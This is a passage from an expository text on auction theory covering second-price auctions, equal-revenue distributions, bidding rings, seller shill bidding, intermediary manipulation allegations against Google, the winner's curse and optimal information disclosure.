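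A seller can do much worse than half. Suppose there are two bidders, and each one's value exceeds x with probability 1/x for x between 1 and 100, and equals 100 with the remaining probability, 1/100. A seller who offers one bidder any price p from 1 to 100 sells with probability 1/p, and so earns 1 on average. This is the equal-revenue distribution, cut off at 100.

The average highest value is

1 + ∫ (1 − (1 − 1/x)²) dx = 1 + ∫ (2/x − 1/x²) dx ≈ 9.22, taken over x from 1 to 100

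Both values exceed x with probability 1/x², so the average price is 1 + ∫ 1/x² dx = 1.99. The winner keeps an average of 7.23, or 78% of the gain. At least one bidder has a value above 10 in 19% of auctions, but the price exceeds 10 only when both do, which happens in 1%.

The seller can't recover any of this with a reserve, as the virtual values show. Below 100, the density is 1/x², so (1 − F)/f = (1/x)/(1/x²) = x, and the virtual value is x − x = 0. Selling slightly more often to bidders with value 50 brings in 50 per additional sale, but the seller loses the same amount because she must charge bidders with higher values less. No bidder has a value above 100, so the virtual value at 100 is 100.

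Expected revenue is the winner's average virtual value, so a sale adds to it only when the winner's value is 100. At least one bidder has that value with probability 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, so no auction can earn more than 100 × 0.0199 = 1.99 on average. The second-price auction earns this maximum with no reserve or with any reserve from 1 to 100, because it always sells to a bidder of value 100 when there is one.

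Bachrach and colleagues prove the same result for any range from a to b and any number of bidders, with revenue of b(1 − (1 − a/b)^n). With ten bidders and a range from 1 to 100, revenue is 9.56, while the highest value averages 28.21. Raising the upper limit reduces the seller's share further. With two bidders and an upper limit of one million, the highest value averages 27.6, but revenue is just under 2. A later section covers equal-revenue distributions as worst cases for a seller who knows little about F.

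### What thin tails guarantee

The equal-revenue distribution is regular, since its virtual value never falls. Regularity alone therefore doesn't guarantee the seller a fixed share of the gain. A stronger condition, that the hazard rate never falls as the value rises, does guarantee a fixed share.

The argument compares the gap between the top two values with the gaps further down. Schweizer and Szech (2017), in *Revenues and Welfare in Auctions with Information Release*, use a general formula for these gaps. An amount x lies between the kth- and (k+1)th-highest values when exactly k bidders are above it, so the average gap is

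C(n, k)·∫ F(x)^(n−k)·(1 − F(x))^k dx

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bidders from n. Dividing by the density of the kth-highest value shows that this gap equals 1/k times the average of (1 − F)/f at that value. If the hazard rate never falls, (1 − F)/f is at least as large at lower values as at higher ones. The kth gap is therefore at least 1/k of the winner's average rent.

The highest value is the sum of all n gaps, counting the distance from the lowest value down to zero as the last. On average, it is at least the rent multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. The winner therefore keeps at most this fraction of the gain:

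1/(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n)

Exponential values have a constant hazard rate and reach this limit, so the exponential column of the table shows the seller's worst case among all such distributions. Even without a reserve, the seller gets at least a third of the gain with two bidders, about two-thirds with ten and 78% with 50.

With one bidder there is no second bid, but the same condition, that (1 − F)/f never rises, helps a seller who posts a price. Let y = −ln(1 − F(v)), which is exponential with mean 1 whatever F is. The slope of v as a function of y is (1 − F)/f. Since this slope never rises, the value at y = 1 is at least the average value, by Jensen's inequality. The bidder accepts a price set at that value with probability 1/e, so the seller earns on average at least 1/e, or 37%, of the bidder's average value. For the equal-revenue distribution, the seller earns 1 on average and the bidder's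 average value is 5.61, so the share is 18%.

A weaker condition limits the size of the rent. Suppose that, for any threshold t, bidders with values above t exceed it on average by no more than the mean value of all bidders. Reliability engineers call such a distribution "new better than used in expectation", because the expected remaining life of a used part is never longer than the expected life of a new one. Kochar, Li and Xu (2007), in *Excess wealth order and sample spacings*, show that the average rent is then at most one bidder's mean value, however many bidders there are. This is because, when the runner-up's value is t, the winner's value is a draw from the part of F above t, so the condition limits the average gap between them. Once the rent has reached its limit, any further rise in the average highest value goes to the seller.

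### Spreading values around the same mean

Variance is a poor guide to how much the winner keeps, because the effect of spreading values apart depends on where in the distribution they lie. Earlier, we wrote revenue as a weighted average of the values at each rank, with weights S′(q) that rise up to rank (n−2)/(n−1) and then fall. Suppose some values move apart while their mean and the order of the bidders stay the same. Revenue increases if all of these values lie below rank (n−2)/(n−1), because the values that rise have larger weights than those that fall, and decreases if they all lie above it.

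Suppose the lower half of bidders have value 40 and the upper half 60. The middle column below splits the lower half evenly between 30 and 50, and the last column splits the upper half evenly between 50 and 70.

| Number of bidders | 40, 40, 60, 60 | 30, 50, 60, 60 | 40, 40, 50, 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.00 | 43.75 | 43.75 |
| 3 | 50.00 | 51.88 | 48.13 |
| 10 | 59.79 | 59.89 | 65.01 |

With three bidders, the dividing rank is 1/2, so the lower split raises revenue and the upper split lowers it. With ten bidders, the dividing rank is 8/9, and the upper split includes ranks on both sides of it. A bidder in the top quarter usually sets the price, so the gain there outweighs the loss elsewhere.

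With two bidders, the dividing rank is 0, so spreading values always lowers revenue. This also follows from the sum of the two bids, v(1) + v(2), which averages twice the mean value. The average price is therefore the mean value minus half the average rent. With the mean fixed, each extra unit of average rent lowers the average price by half a unit and raises the winner's average value by half a unit.

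With more bidders, the winner and the seller can both gain from a spread, because the average highest value rises. The corresponding weights for the rent fall up to rank (n−2)/n and rise above it. With five bidders, a spread confined to ranks below 0.6 raises revenue and lowers the rent. A spread between 0.6 and 0.75 raises both, and one above 0.75 lowers revenue and raises the rent.

In an example from Schweizer and Szech, with their values multiplied by six, two-thirds of bidders have value 2 and the rest have value 5. Splitting the lower group evenly between 1 and 3 keeps the mean at 3, but the effect on the winner's average rent depends on the number of bidders. With two bidders, the rent rises from 1.33 to 1.78. With three, it stays at 1.33. With four, it falls from 1.19 to 0.99, because the runner-up is often a bidder whose value the split raised from 2 to 3, closer to the winner's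 5.

Some kinds of spread raise the rent for every number of bidders. For any rank p, let W(p) be the average amount by which a bidder's value exceeds the value at rank p, counting bidders below it as zero. Integrating the rent formula by parts gives

E[v(1) − v(2)] = n(n−1)·∫ p^(n−2)·W(p) dp, taken over p from 0 to 1

If one distribution has a larger W(p) than another at every p, its average rent is therefore larger for any n. Statisticians call this comparison of W(p) the *excess wealth order*. Xiaohu Li published the result in 2005. Kochar and colleagues strengthened it by showing that anyone who prefers more money to less and likes risk would also choose the rent from the distribution with the larger W(p).

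An earlier paper, *Mean sample spacings, sample size and variability in an auction-theoretic framework* (2004), compared distributions by the *star order* instead, which holds when the ratio of their values at the same rank rises with rank. Its theorem covered the gaps between all neighbouring bids, but Schweizer and Szech report that a later article proved it wrong. The conclusion about the top two bids still holds, because the star order implies the excess wealth order for distributions with equal means.

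Adding independent noise to every bidder's value can also spread the values out. Jia, Harstad and Rothkopf prove in *Information Variability Impacts in Auctions* that with two bidders this never lowers the average rent. Suppose the two values differ by 10 and the two noise terms by 4. The larger noise term is equally likely to fall on either bidder, so the new gap is 14 or 6, which averages 10. If the noise terms differ by 16, the new gap is 26 or 6, which averages 16. With more bidders, the result still holds if the hazard rate of the original values never falls, or if the logarithm of their density is concave, as it is for uniform and normal values.

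Jia and colleagues also give examples in which noise has the opposite effect:

- *A smaller rent.* They simulated 50 bidders with values from a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and added normal noise with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5. The average rent fell from 8.49 to 7.57. Without noise, the top two values were far out in the thin tail, where gaps are wide. The noise made it likelier that the top two would come from the crowded part of the distribution.
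- *Lower revenue.* With three bidders, they added very skewed noise that raised each bidder's value by 1 on average. The average price fell from 8.25 to 3.69. The noise raised a few values enormously and lowered most of them, and with three bidders the price is the middle value.

Some auction rules spread out the bids. Stourm and Bax (2017), in *Incorporating Hidden Costs of Annoying Ads in Display Auctions*, study a second-price auction in which the publisher first subtracts from each bid the estimated cost of annoying its readers with the ad. The winner pays the runner-up's adjusted bid plus the cost of their own ad. In an example with ten advertisers, the top two bids are 6.04 and 5.57, a gap of 0.47. After the adjustment, they are 4.59 and 3.84, a gap of 0.75. The winning advertiser earns more, and the publisher's revenue net of annoyance costs also rises, from 3.37 to 3.84. Stourm and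 Bax show that advertisers gain on average if enough of them compete.

### Unequal bidders

Bidders may differ in strength even before they learn their values. Whether a seller earns more from such bidders or from a comparable group of equal ones depends on what "comparable" means. Cantillon (2008), in *The effect of bidders' asymmetries on expected revenue in auctions*, compares the unequal bidders with identical ones whose highest value has the same distribution. Each identical bidder's distribution function is the geometric mean of the originals, (F_1·F_2·...·F_n)^(1/n). The total gain available from the sale is then the same in both cases, but it may be divided differently. Cantillon shows that the seller earns at least as much from the identical bidders in both first-price and second-price auctions.

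For the second-price auction, the proof takes a few lines. Let P be the product of all the F_i at some amount x. The formula given earlier for unequal bidders can be written as

G2(x) = P·(1/F_1 + 1/F_2 + ... + 1/F_n − (n−1))

With P fixed, the sum of the reciprocals is smallest when all the F_i are equal. So for every x, the price is least likely to be at or below x when the bidders are identical, which makes the average price highest.

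*Semiparametric Quantile Models for Ascending Auctions with Asymmetric Bidders* (2019) describes a family of distributions that Cantillon uses as an illustration. Each bidder's distribution function is a common F raised to a power, and the power measures the bidder's strength. Economists have used this family to model mergers and joint bidding, because a group of k equal bidders who act as one has the highest of k values, with distribution function F^k. Take four people with values uniform between 0 and 1 and let them combine in different ways:

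| Who bids | Average highest value | Average price | Winner's average rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate bidders | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Two pairs | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| A group of three against one person | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Cantillon's equal-strength counterpart to a group of three against one is two pairs. The seller earns 0.08 less from three against one than from two pairs, or about 16% less.

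The result would not hold if the identical bidders matched the unequal ones only on average. Suppose two bidders always have value 1 and a third always has value 0, so the price is always 1. If each of the three instead independently had value 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, the price would be 1 in only 74% of auctions. In Cantillon's comparison, all three identical bidders have value 1, so the seller earns 1, the same as with the unequal bidders.

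Tang and Wang instead hold the distribution of the price fixed and look at the highest value. Among independent bidders, the highest value is smallest when the bidders are identical, so identical bidders leave the winner the least rent for a given price distribution. In the earlier examples with prices uniform between 0 and 1, the winner keeps 1/3 on average with two identical bidders and 1/2 when one bidder's value is always 1.

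Weakening one bidder can never raise revenue in a second-price auction without a reserve, because lowering one bidder's value cannot raise the second-highest value. *An Explicit Solution for the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Arbitrary Type Distributions* (2026) proves that in an all-pay auction, weakening one of two equal bidders always lowers revenue. But if the bidders already differ, weakening the weaker one further can raise it.

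### Bidders who often do not turn up

A person may follow an auction site for years but want the item on sale only occasionally. We can treat an absent bidder as having a value of 0. If a bidder is present with probability s and, when present, has a value drawn from H, then F(x) = 1 − s(1 − H(x)), with a mass of 1 − s at zero.

This mass makes F irregular, even when H is regular. Take a bidder who turns up 20% of the time with a value uniform between 0 and 1. At a price of p, the item sells with probability 0.2(1 − p) and expected revenue is 0.2p(1 − p). As the price falls from 1 to 0, the chance of a sale rises from 0 to 0.2, while expected revenue rises to 0.05 at a price of 1/2 and then falls back to 0. Marginal revenue approaches −1 as the price nears 0. The seller can raise the chance of a sale above 0.2 only by giving the item to absent bidders, which leaves revenue at 0. Marginal revenue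 therefore jumps from −1 to 0, but regularity requires that it never increase as the chance of a sale rises.

The best reserve and the virtual values above it do not change, because s cancels from (1 − F)/f. Tang and Wang call such a distribution *regular above the reserve*, and the second-price auction with that reserve is still optimal. But the reserve now adds much more revenue. With ten regular i.i.d. bidders, the guarantee of 1 − 1/n described earlier means that a reserve can raise average revenue by at most 11%. With ten of the occasional bidders just described, a reserve of 1/2 raises it from 0.276 to 0.376, or by 36%.

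Attracting another bidder is also no longer a good substitute for a reserve, because Bulow and Klemperer's result requires regularity. Eleven occasional bidders without a reserve bring in 0.310. A seller without a reserve would need 14 bidders to earn more than a seller with ten bidders and a reserve.

Even with many potential bidders, the winner can keep much of the value if few turn up at a time. In an example from Tang and Wang, bidders have value 1 when present, and the price is 0 or 1 with equal probability. With more potential bidders, each must turn up less often to produce these prices, and when there are very many, an average of about 1.7 come to each auction. Nobody comes 19% of the time, and exactly one bidder comes 31% of the time and pays nothing. A reserve of 1 makes lone bidders pay 1, which raises average revenue from 0.5 to about 0.81.

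With no reserve, the winner's average rent is also largest when each bidder either has a high value or stays away. If values lie between 0 and 1, the integrand n·F^(n−1)·(1 − F) is largest when F(x) = (n−1)/n at every x below 1. Each bidder then has value 1 with probability 1/n and value 0 otherwise, so on average one bidder is interested. The average rent is 1/2 with two bidders and 0.39 with ten. Bachrach and colleagues find that the same kind of distribution gives the lowest average price when the average highest value is fixed. If that average is 0.5 and there are two bidders, each has value 1 with probability 0.293 and value 0 otherwise, and the average price is 0.086.

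With a reserve of 1, the seller would capture this entire rent without losing a sale. But in the equal-revenue example, the seller can reduce the winner's gain of 7.23 only by giving up sales worth as much.

Average prices also depend on how evenly bidders spread across auctions. With values uniform between 0 and 1, two auctions with three bidders each have an average price of 0.50. If one has two bidders and the other four, the average is 0.47. Overby and Kannan (2015), in *How reduced search costs and the distribution of bidder participation affect auction prices*, show that a more even spread often raises prices when total demand stays the same. Online search can even out the spread by helping bidders move from crowded auctions to quiet ones. The effect depends partly on the average number of bidders per auction. If that average is one, an even spread puts one bidder in each auction, and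 the price is always zero. Putting two bidders in half the auctions and none in the rest raises the average price to 1/6.

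## When the second-highest bid is not the second-highest value

The price equals the second-highest value only if the runner-up knows what the item is worth to them, bids that amount and does not collude with other bidders, and if nobody tampers with the bids. Each condition can fail, and each failure changes the distribution of the price differently.

### Bidding rings

Suppose Ann and Ben agree not to compete for the painting. Ann bids 100, Ben stays away, and Ann pays Cleo's 40 instead of Ben's 70. The other pairs gain nothing. If Ann teams up with Cleo, Ben still sets the price at 70, and if Ben teams up with Cleo, Ann still wins at 70. A *ring*, as dealers call such a group, gains only when its members hold the two highest values. Graham and Marshall (1987) start from this observation in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*.

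With three bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, a bidding ring of two holds the top two values in a third of auctions. In those auctions the price falls from the second-highest value to the third-highest, a drop of 1/4 on average. Mean revenue therefore falls by 1/12, from 1/2 to 5/12.

For a ring of k members among n bidders, the price is at most x in two cases. Either no outsider has a value above x, or exactly one outsider does and everyone else, including the whole ring, is at or below x. Adding the probabilities gives

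G2(x) = F(x)^(n−k) + (n−k)·(1 − F(x))·F(x)^(n−1)

In the three-bidder example, the probability that the price is at or below x is x + x²(1 − x), so the price is at or below 1/2 in 62.5% of auctions, compared with 50% without the ring. A seller who did not know about the ring and estimated the distribution of values from these prices as if three people had competed would conclude that 58% of bidders have values below 1/2, when 50% do.

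The seller's loss depends mostly on how many outsiders remain. With ten uniform bidders, a ring of two lowers the mean price from 0.818 to 0.816, and a ring of five lowers it to 0.788. A ring of nine leaves only one outsider and lowers the mean price to 0.49.

A ring has to decide who bids and how to share the savings without knowing its members' values. Graham and Marshall give a scheme that does both. Before the sale, members report their values to an outsider who acts as the ring's banker. The member with the highest report bids that amount in the auction, and the rest stay away. If the ring wins, the winner pays the seller the auction price and pays the banker the amount, if any, by which the ring's second-highest report exceeds that price. Ann would pay the seller 40 and the banker 30, a total of 70. She would pay the same total without a ring, so she has no more reason to misreport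 her value to the banker than she had to misstate her bid.

In return, the banker pays every member a fixed sum before each sale. With three bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 100, the banker of a two-member ring collects money in a third of auctions, averaging 25 each time, which is enough to pay each member about 4.17 per auction. Members receive this whether or not they win, so joining is worthwhile whatever their value.

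The second-price rule also makes the agreement easy to keep. If Ben broke his promise and bid 70, he would still lose to Ann's bid of 100. In a first-price auction, as Klemperer points out, Ann would have to keep her bid just over 40 to profit from the ring, and Ben could then bid slightly more and take the painting. *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2006) shows that a ring unable to control its members' bids can still end all competition among them in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price one.

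*Collusion through Communication in Auctions* reports first-price and second-price laboratory auctions between pairs of bidders with values from 0 to 100 points. Letting the bidders talk beforehand changed the outcomes substantially, even though nobody could enforce their promises.

### Raising the reserve against a ring

Graham and Marshall interviewed people who regularly took part in rings and auctioneers who regularly fought them. One retired auctioneer said that in 40 years he had never attended a sale without a ring. The auctioneers' usual defence was to set a higher reserve, and the earlier condition for the best reserve, G2(r) − G1(r) = r·g1(r), explains why. A ring leaves the highest value as it was, so G1 and g1 do not change. But it raises G2, so at the old reserve the gain from a small increase now exceeds the loss. For three uniform bidders the figures are:

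| Ring | Revenue, no reserve | Revenue, r = 0.5 | Best reserve | Revenue at best reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.531 | 0.50 | 0.531 |
| Two of the three | 0.417 | 0.505 | 0.56 | 0.509 |
| All three | 0 | 0.438 | 0.63 | 0.472 |

Most of the protection against a ring comes from having a reserve at all. When two of the three bidders collude, a seller with the ordinary reserve of 0.5 earns slightly more than three honest bidders would pay without a reserve, and adjusting the reserve for the ring adds only 0.004 to revenue. Adjusting it matters more when all three collude, because the seller can then sell only at the reserve price.

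Graham and Marshall prove that the best reserve rises with the size of the ring. They also show that, at any given reserve, each member's expected gain rises as the ring grows. They predict that every bidder will join the ring and that the seller will set the reserve for a ring of that size. With fewer than five bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, this outcome leaves the bidders worse off than if rings were impossible. Three bidders competing against a reserve of 0.50 gain a total of 0.172 on average, while a ring of three facing a reserve of 0.63 gains 0.159. The ring forms anyway because, once the seller has set the reserve, bidders do better by joining than by competing.

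According to Marshall and Marx's *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, the rules for registering bidders and releasing information during a second-price or ascending auction can block some kinds of collusion or accidentally help them.

### False bids by the seller

A seller can also bid. If she bids before seeing the other bids, she has only set a reserve. Milgrom and Weber (1982) point out in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* that an announced reserve r works exactly as if the seller had bid r. Vickrey feared that the seller would bid after opening the envelopes. If she sees bids of 100, 70 and 40, she can add a bid of 99 and collect 99 instead of 70. The price is then almost the highest value in every auction, so its distribution is approximately G1 instead of G2. With three unsuspecting uniform bidders, mean revenue rises from 1/2 to almost 3/4.

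The seller gains from cheating only while the bidders are unsuspecting. If they know that she always charges the winner nearly the full bid, they are in effect in a first-price auction, and with three bidders whose values are uniformly distributed from zero, each should bid two-thirds of their value. If they expect her to cheat half the time, each should bid four-fifths. Ann, who values the item at 100, then bids 80, and Ben, who values it at 70, bids 56. Ann pays 56 when the seller is honest and nearly 80 when she isn't. Average revenue is half the maximum possible value in all these cases, as the revenue equivalence theorem implies. A seller with a reputation for cheating earns no more than an honest one, and her bidders have to work out how many rivals they face and how often she cheats.

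In an ascending auction the seller knows less, because she sees where Ben drops out but not how far Ann would go. Auctioneers told Graham and Marshall about *lift-lining*, in which they invent a higher bid when they think the last bidder will go higher. Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 100 and Ben drops out at 70. Ann's value is then equally likely to be anywhere from 70 to 100. She will top an invented bid of 75 with probability 5/6, and if she doesn't, the item stays unsold. The invented bid therefore earns 62.5 on average, less than the 70 already on offer.

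If the bidding had stopped at 30, using invented bids to push the price to 50 would earn 50 × 5/7 ≈ 35.7 on average, which is more than 30, but an announced reserve of 50 would have earned the same amount. With independent private values, a regular F and bidders who act separately, invented bids in an ascending auction therefore earn the seller no more than a good reserve does.

Graham and Marshall consider an auction in which one bidder's value is the highest of several draws, as a bidding ring's would be. If the bidding stops low, that bidder probably still has a high value, so the auctioneer should push the price up further than if the bidding had stopped high. A ring can prevent this by having a second member bid against the first, sometimes up to an invented limit. In their model, the auctioneer then can't infer from the stopping price whether a ring member is winning, and the best response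 is again a fixed reserve.

### An intermediary between the bidders and the seller

Online advertising adds another party, because software often bids on behalf of many advertisers at once. Google runs both Google Ads, a buying tool for advertisers, and AdX, an exchange where website publishers sell advertising space. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Google Manipulated Digital Ad Prices and Hurt Publishers, Per DOJ*, AdX used a second-price auction until late 2019.

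In January 2023 the Justice Department and eight states sued Google, alleging that it had manipulated auctions to monopolise advertising technology. HackerNoon's *Google Manipulates Auctions to Protect Its Position* (2023) reprints part of their complaint, which alleges that Google kept revenue that should have gone to publishers and called the plan Project Bernanke. AdExchanger's *More Details Revealed on Project Bernanke and Jedi Blue* summarises another complaint, which alleges that Google paid publishers based on a low bid, charged advertisers based on a higher one, and kept the difference or used it to raise a bid in a later auction.

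In an invented example of such a scheme, two advertisers who use the same intermediary bid 100 and 70, and an outsider bids 40. The intermediary passes on the 100 and withholds the 70, so the publisher receives 40. The intermediary charges its winning advertiser 70 as usual and keeps the other 30. The publisher is in the same position as the seller facing Ann and Ben's ring, but here the intermediary gets the difference instead of the bidders.

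In a second auction, the intermediary's advertisers bid 60 and 50, and an outsider bids 80. If the intermediary submitted its bids honestly, the outsider would win the space and pay 60. Instead, the intermediary raises its top bid above 80, wins, pays the publisher 80 and charges its advertiser 50. It covers the loss of 30 with the 30 it kept from the first auction. The publisher receives 20 more in this auction, but 120 instead of 130 over the two. The intermediary breaks even and wins both auctions instead of one.

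The courts have so far established less than the complaints allege. In 2022 a federal court in New York refused to dismiss claims about Bernanke, but at that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. In April 2025 the federal court in Virginia that heard the Justice Department's case ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' ad servers and for ad exchanges. The practices it condemned included Last Look, which let AdX see the best rival price before bidding, but this is a different way of holding prices down from Bernanke. The description of Bernanke here comes from the complaints.

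### When bidders do not know what the item is worth

So far, each bidder has known their own value. But companies bidding for an oil lease can only estimate its value, which is roughly the same for all of them (a *common value*). The company with the highest estimate tends to win, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high, even if each one is right on average. This is the *winner's curse*. Milgrom and Weber cite petroleum engineers who blamed it for oil companies' low profits on offshore leases in the 1960s.

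Milgrom and Weber work out how to bid in a second-price auction under these conditions. Let V be what the item is worth to a bidder, X the bidder's own estimate and Y the highest estimate among the rivals. In equilibrium, a bidder with estimate x bids

v(x, x) = the average of V when X = x and Y = x

Each bidder bids what the item would be worth on average if their strongest rival's estimate matched their own. When everyone follows this rule, the price is v(y, y), where y is the runner-up's estimate, so y can be inferred from the price. For a bidder with estimate x, winning is worth v(x, y) on average. This exceeds the price exactly when x is greater than y, which is also when the bidder wins, so nobody regrets the rule on average.

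Suppose an item's worth could lie anywhere in a very wide range, with all amounts equally likely, and three bidders estimate it independently, each with an error equally likely to be anywhere from -60 to +60. If two bidders tie for the highest estimate, their estimates are probably too high. Let q be the fraction of possible errors that are below theirs. The chance that the third estimate is lower is also q, so higher values of q are likelier in such a tie. The average is 2/3, which corresponds to an error of +20. Each bidder should therefore bid 20 less than their estimate, which is the item's expected worth if they are tied for the highest. If Ann, Ben and Cleo have estimates of 100, 70 and 40, they bid 80, 50 and 20, and Ann pays Ben's bid of 50.

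The amount to subtract is 60(n−2)/n, which grows with the number of bidders, so bidders now need to know how many rivals they have. Not needing to know this was one of the main attractions of the second-price rule. Bidding v(x, x) is also not a dominant strategy, since it is best only if the others do it too.

### Why an ascending auction then earns more

In an ascending auction, Cleo drops out at 40, the amount the item would be worth on average if all three estimates were 40. Ben now knows her estimate. If Ann's estimate matched his 70, the item's worth would lie between 10 and 100, because no estimate is off by more than 60. Ben therefore stays until the middle of that range, 55, and Ann pays 55 instead of 50.

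Cleo's exit doesn't always help the seller. If her estimate had been 20, Ben would have dropped out at 45. But the second and third estimates are 30 apart on average, so the runner-up drops out at an average of 15 below their own estimate, compared with 20 in the sealed auction.

The table extends this to more bidders. Each figure is the average price minus the item's true worth.

| Number of bidders | Second-price, everyone naively bids their estimate | First-price | Second-price | Ascending |
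|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −30 | −20 | −15 |
| 5 | +20 | −20 | −16 | −10 |
| 10 | +38 | −11 | −10 | −5 |

The naive column shows the winner's curse. With three bidders, the second-price rule hides it because the price is the middle estimate, which is right on average. With ten bidders, the price averages 38 more than the item is worth.

Milgrom and Weber prove that the ranking in the last three columns holds generally, with ties possible, if bidders are symmetric and risk-neutral and their estimates are *affiliated*, which roughly means that a high estimate by one bidder makes high estimates by the others more likely. They explain that the winner profits from private information, and that this profit shrinks when the price depends on the losers' estimates. Because those estimates are related to the winner's own, the price tends to rise with the winner's estimate even when the winner's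 bid stays the same. The price depends on no rival's estimate in a first-price auction, on one rival's in a second-price auction, and on all the losers' in an ascending auction. Klemperer calls this the *linkage principle*. The side bets in Myerson's example of full extraction exploit the same relationship between estimates more aggressively.

Affiliation has a smaller effect when values have no common element. If bidders know their own values, the second-price and ascending auctions still earn the same, no matter how closely the values are related, and only the first-price auction earns less.

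A common value also changes how a reserve affects bids. Suppose Ann and Ben each know one of two amounts, both uniform between 0 and 50, and the item is worth their sum. Without a reserve, each bids twice the amount they know. With a reserve of 60, someone who knows 40 is just willing to take part, because if they win at the reserve, the other amount is below 40 and averages 20. But their equilibrium bid is 80, because the item is worth 80 if they tie with a rival who also knows 40. Nobody bids between 60 and 80, so the price is either 60 or at least 80. If values were private and spread over the whole range, some bids would fall between 60 and 80.

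The advantage of the ascending auction can disappear if one bidder has a slight edge. In the example without a reserve, the price is twice the smaller amount, which averages 33. Suppose the item is worth slightly more to Ann than to Ben. She bids slightly higher, so winning against her is worse news for Ben. He bids lower, which makes it safer for Ann to bid higher still. This continues until Ben drops out at the amount he knows, Ann always wins, and the price averages 25. Klemperer's survey reports the same pattern in takeovers, where a small shareholding in the target can be an enormous advantage. A first-price auction hardly changes when one bidder has a small edge, so it can then earn much more than an ascending auction.

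## Changing the bids by choosing what bidders know

An oil company estimates the value of a lease from its own surveys, but in online advertising the seller often holds information that bidders need to estimate their values. A publisher knows something about each visitor from their location and browsing history, while an advertiser knows which kinds of visitor it wants to reach. Neither can estimate the value of showing the ad to a particular visitor without the other's information. By choosing what to reveal about the visitor, the publisher can therefore influence how much each advertiser learns about its own value, and so how the bids are distributed.

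Values are again private and independent, but each bidder starts out knowing only F. A bidder who is unsure of their value should bid its average given what they know, because the argument for truthful bidding applies to that average.

As an earlier comparison showed, a seller with two bidders earns more on average when both value the item at 1/2 than when their values are uniform between 0 and 1, but with ten bidders the seller earns more from uniform values. A seller who controls what bidders know can choose between these cases. If neither of two bidders with uniform values learns their own value, both bid 1/2 and a coin toss decides who wins. Half the time the item goes to the bidder who values it less, so the winner's average value drops from 2/3 to 1/2, but the seller collects all of it. Information makes the item more likely to go to the bidder who values it most, but it also lets the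 winner keep part of that value as an information rent.

### Two bidders

*Revealing information in auctions* (Board, 2009) shows that with two bidders the seller does best to tell them nothing. Suppose that with their current information Ann would bid 60 and Ben 50, so the price is 50. Further information would move their bids up or down, but each bid would still average its current level. The price never exceeds Ben's bid, so it cannot average more than 50. This argument works for any distribution F. It fails with a third bidder, because the second-highest bid can then exceed Ben's.

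An ascending auction earns more than a sealed one when the item has a common value, because bidders learn from seeing when others drop out. This is consistent with Board's result, which concerns a different kind of information. Good news about an oil field raises every company's estimate, so the runner-up's bid rises along with the winner's. News that a visitor likes running shoes instead raises one advertiser's bid and lowers another's, which widens the gap between the top two.

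### The bids that a seller can bring about

Suppose the seller can send each bidder any signal about that bidder's own value, including a noisy one. Let G be the distribution function of the resulting bids. On average, the people who make the top tenth of bids must have values equal to their bids, and no tenth of bidders can have a higher average value than the top tenth of F. The same holds for every other share, so for every rank q

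∫ G⁻¹(t) dt ≤ ∫ F⁻¹(t) dt, taken over t from q to 1

with equality at q = 0, because bids and values have the same mean. This is the majorization condition from the discussion of linearity. A theorem that David Blackwell published in 1951 supplies the converse: some signal produces every G that satisfies the condition.

In the earlier example, where three groups of equal size have values 0, 3 and 9, the following signals produce bids of 1, 4 and 7. Bidders with value 0 hear "low" two-thirds of the time and "middle" otherwise. Bidders with value 9 hear "high" two-thirds of the time and "middle" otherwise. Bidders with value 3 hear each signal a third of the time. Two-thirds of the bidders who hear "high" then have value 9 and one-third have value 3, so they bid their average value, 7. Similarly, bidders who hear "middle" bid 4 and those who hear "low" bid 1.

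### Reveal the low values and pool the high ones

In their 2022 article on disclosure, Bergemann and colleagues found the best signal for a second-price auction without a reserve, assuming that the seller uses the same rule for every bidder. Their key step is to work with the bid at each rank, G⁻¹(q), because expected revenue is linear in it, with weights S′(q). Adding up the steps by which bids rise with rank gives

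R = G⁻¹(0) + ∫ (1 − S(q)) dG⁻¹(q)

A step in the bids at rank q adds to the price whenever the price-setter ranks above q, which has probability 1 − S(q).

Now let C be the *convex hull* of S, the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds S. We can picture it as a string pulled tight underneath the graph of S. Three observations lead to the best rule:

- Putting C in place of S in the formula cannot lower the result, since 1 − C is at least 1 − S and the steps are never negative.
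- The slope of C never falls as rank rises, so with C in the formula, spreading bids out never hurts. The most spread-out bids are the values themselves. No rule can therefore earn more than ∫ C′(q)·F⁻¹(q) dq.
- The seller reaches this ceiling by revealing values where C equals S and pooling them where C lies below S. Within a pool all bids are equal, so there are no steps on which S and C could disagree.

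As the weights showed earlier, S is convex up to rank (n−2)/(n−1) and concave above it. The string therefore follows S up to some rank q* and then runs straight to the point where both rank and S equal 1. At q* the straight part has the same slope as S, which gives

S′(q)·(1 − q) = 1 − S(q)

Bidders ranked below q* learn their exact values. Bidders ranked above it learn only that they are above it, and all bid the average value of that group.

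With three bidders, S(q) = 3q² − 2q³, so the left-hand side is 6q(1 − q)² and the right-hand side factors into (1 − q)²(1 + 2q). Cancelling (1 − q)² leaves 6q = 1 + 2q, so q* = 1/4. With two bidders, S is concave throughout, so the string is a straight line from corner to corner and everyone belongs to the pool. This agrees with Board's result.

If the three bidders have values uniform between 0 and 1, those above 1/4 all bid 0.625. At least two bidders are in this group with probability 54/64. These auctions contribute 0.527 to average revenue, and the rest contribute 0.025. Average revenue is 283/512, or about 0.553, compared with 0.500 if bidders knew either everything or nothing about their values. Compared with full information, the winner's average value falls from 0.750 to 0.618, but the winner's average rent falls more, from 0.250 to 0.065.

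| Number of bidders | Cutoff rank q* | Average number in the pool | Revenue, bidders know nothing | Revenue, bidders know their values | Revenue, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.553 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 2.08 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.686 |
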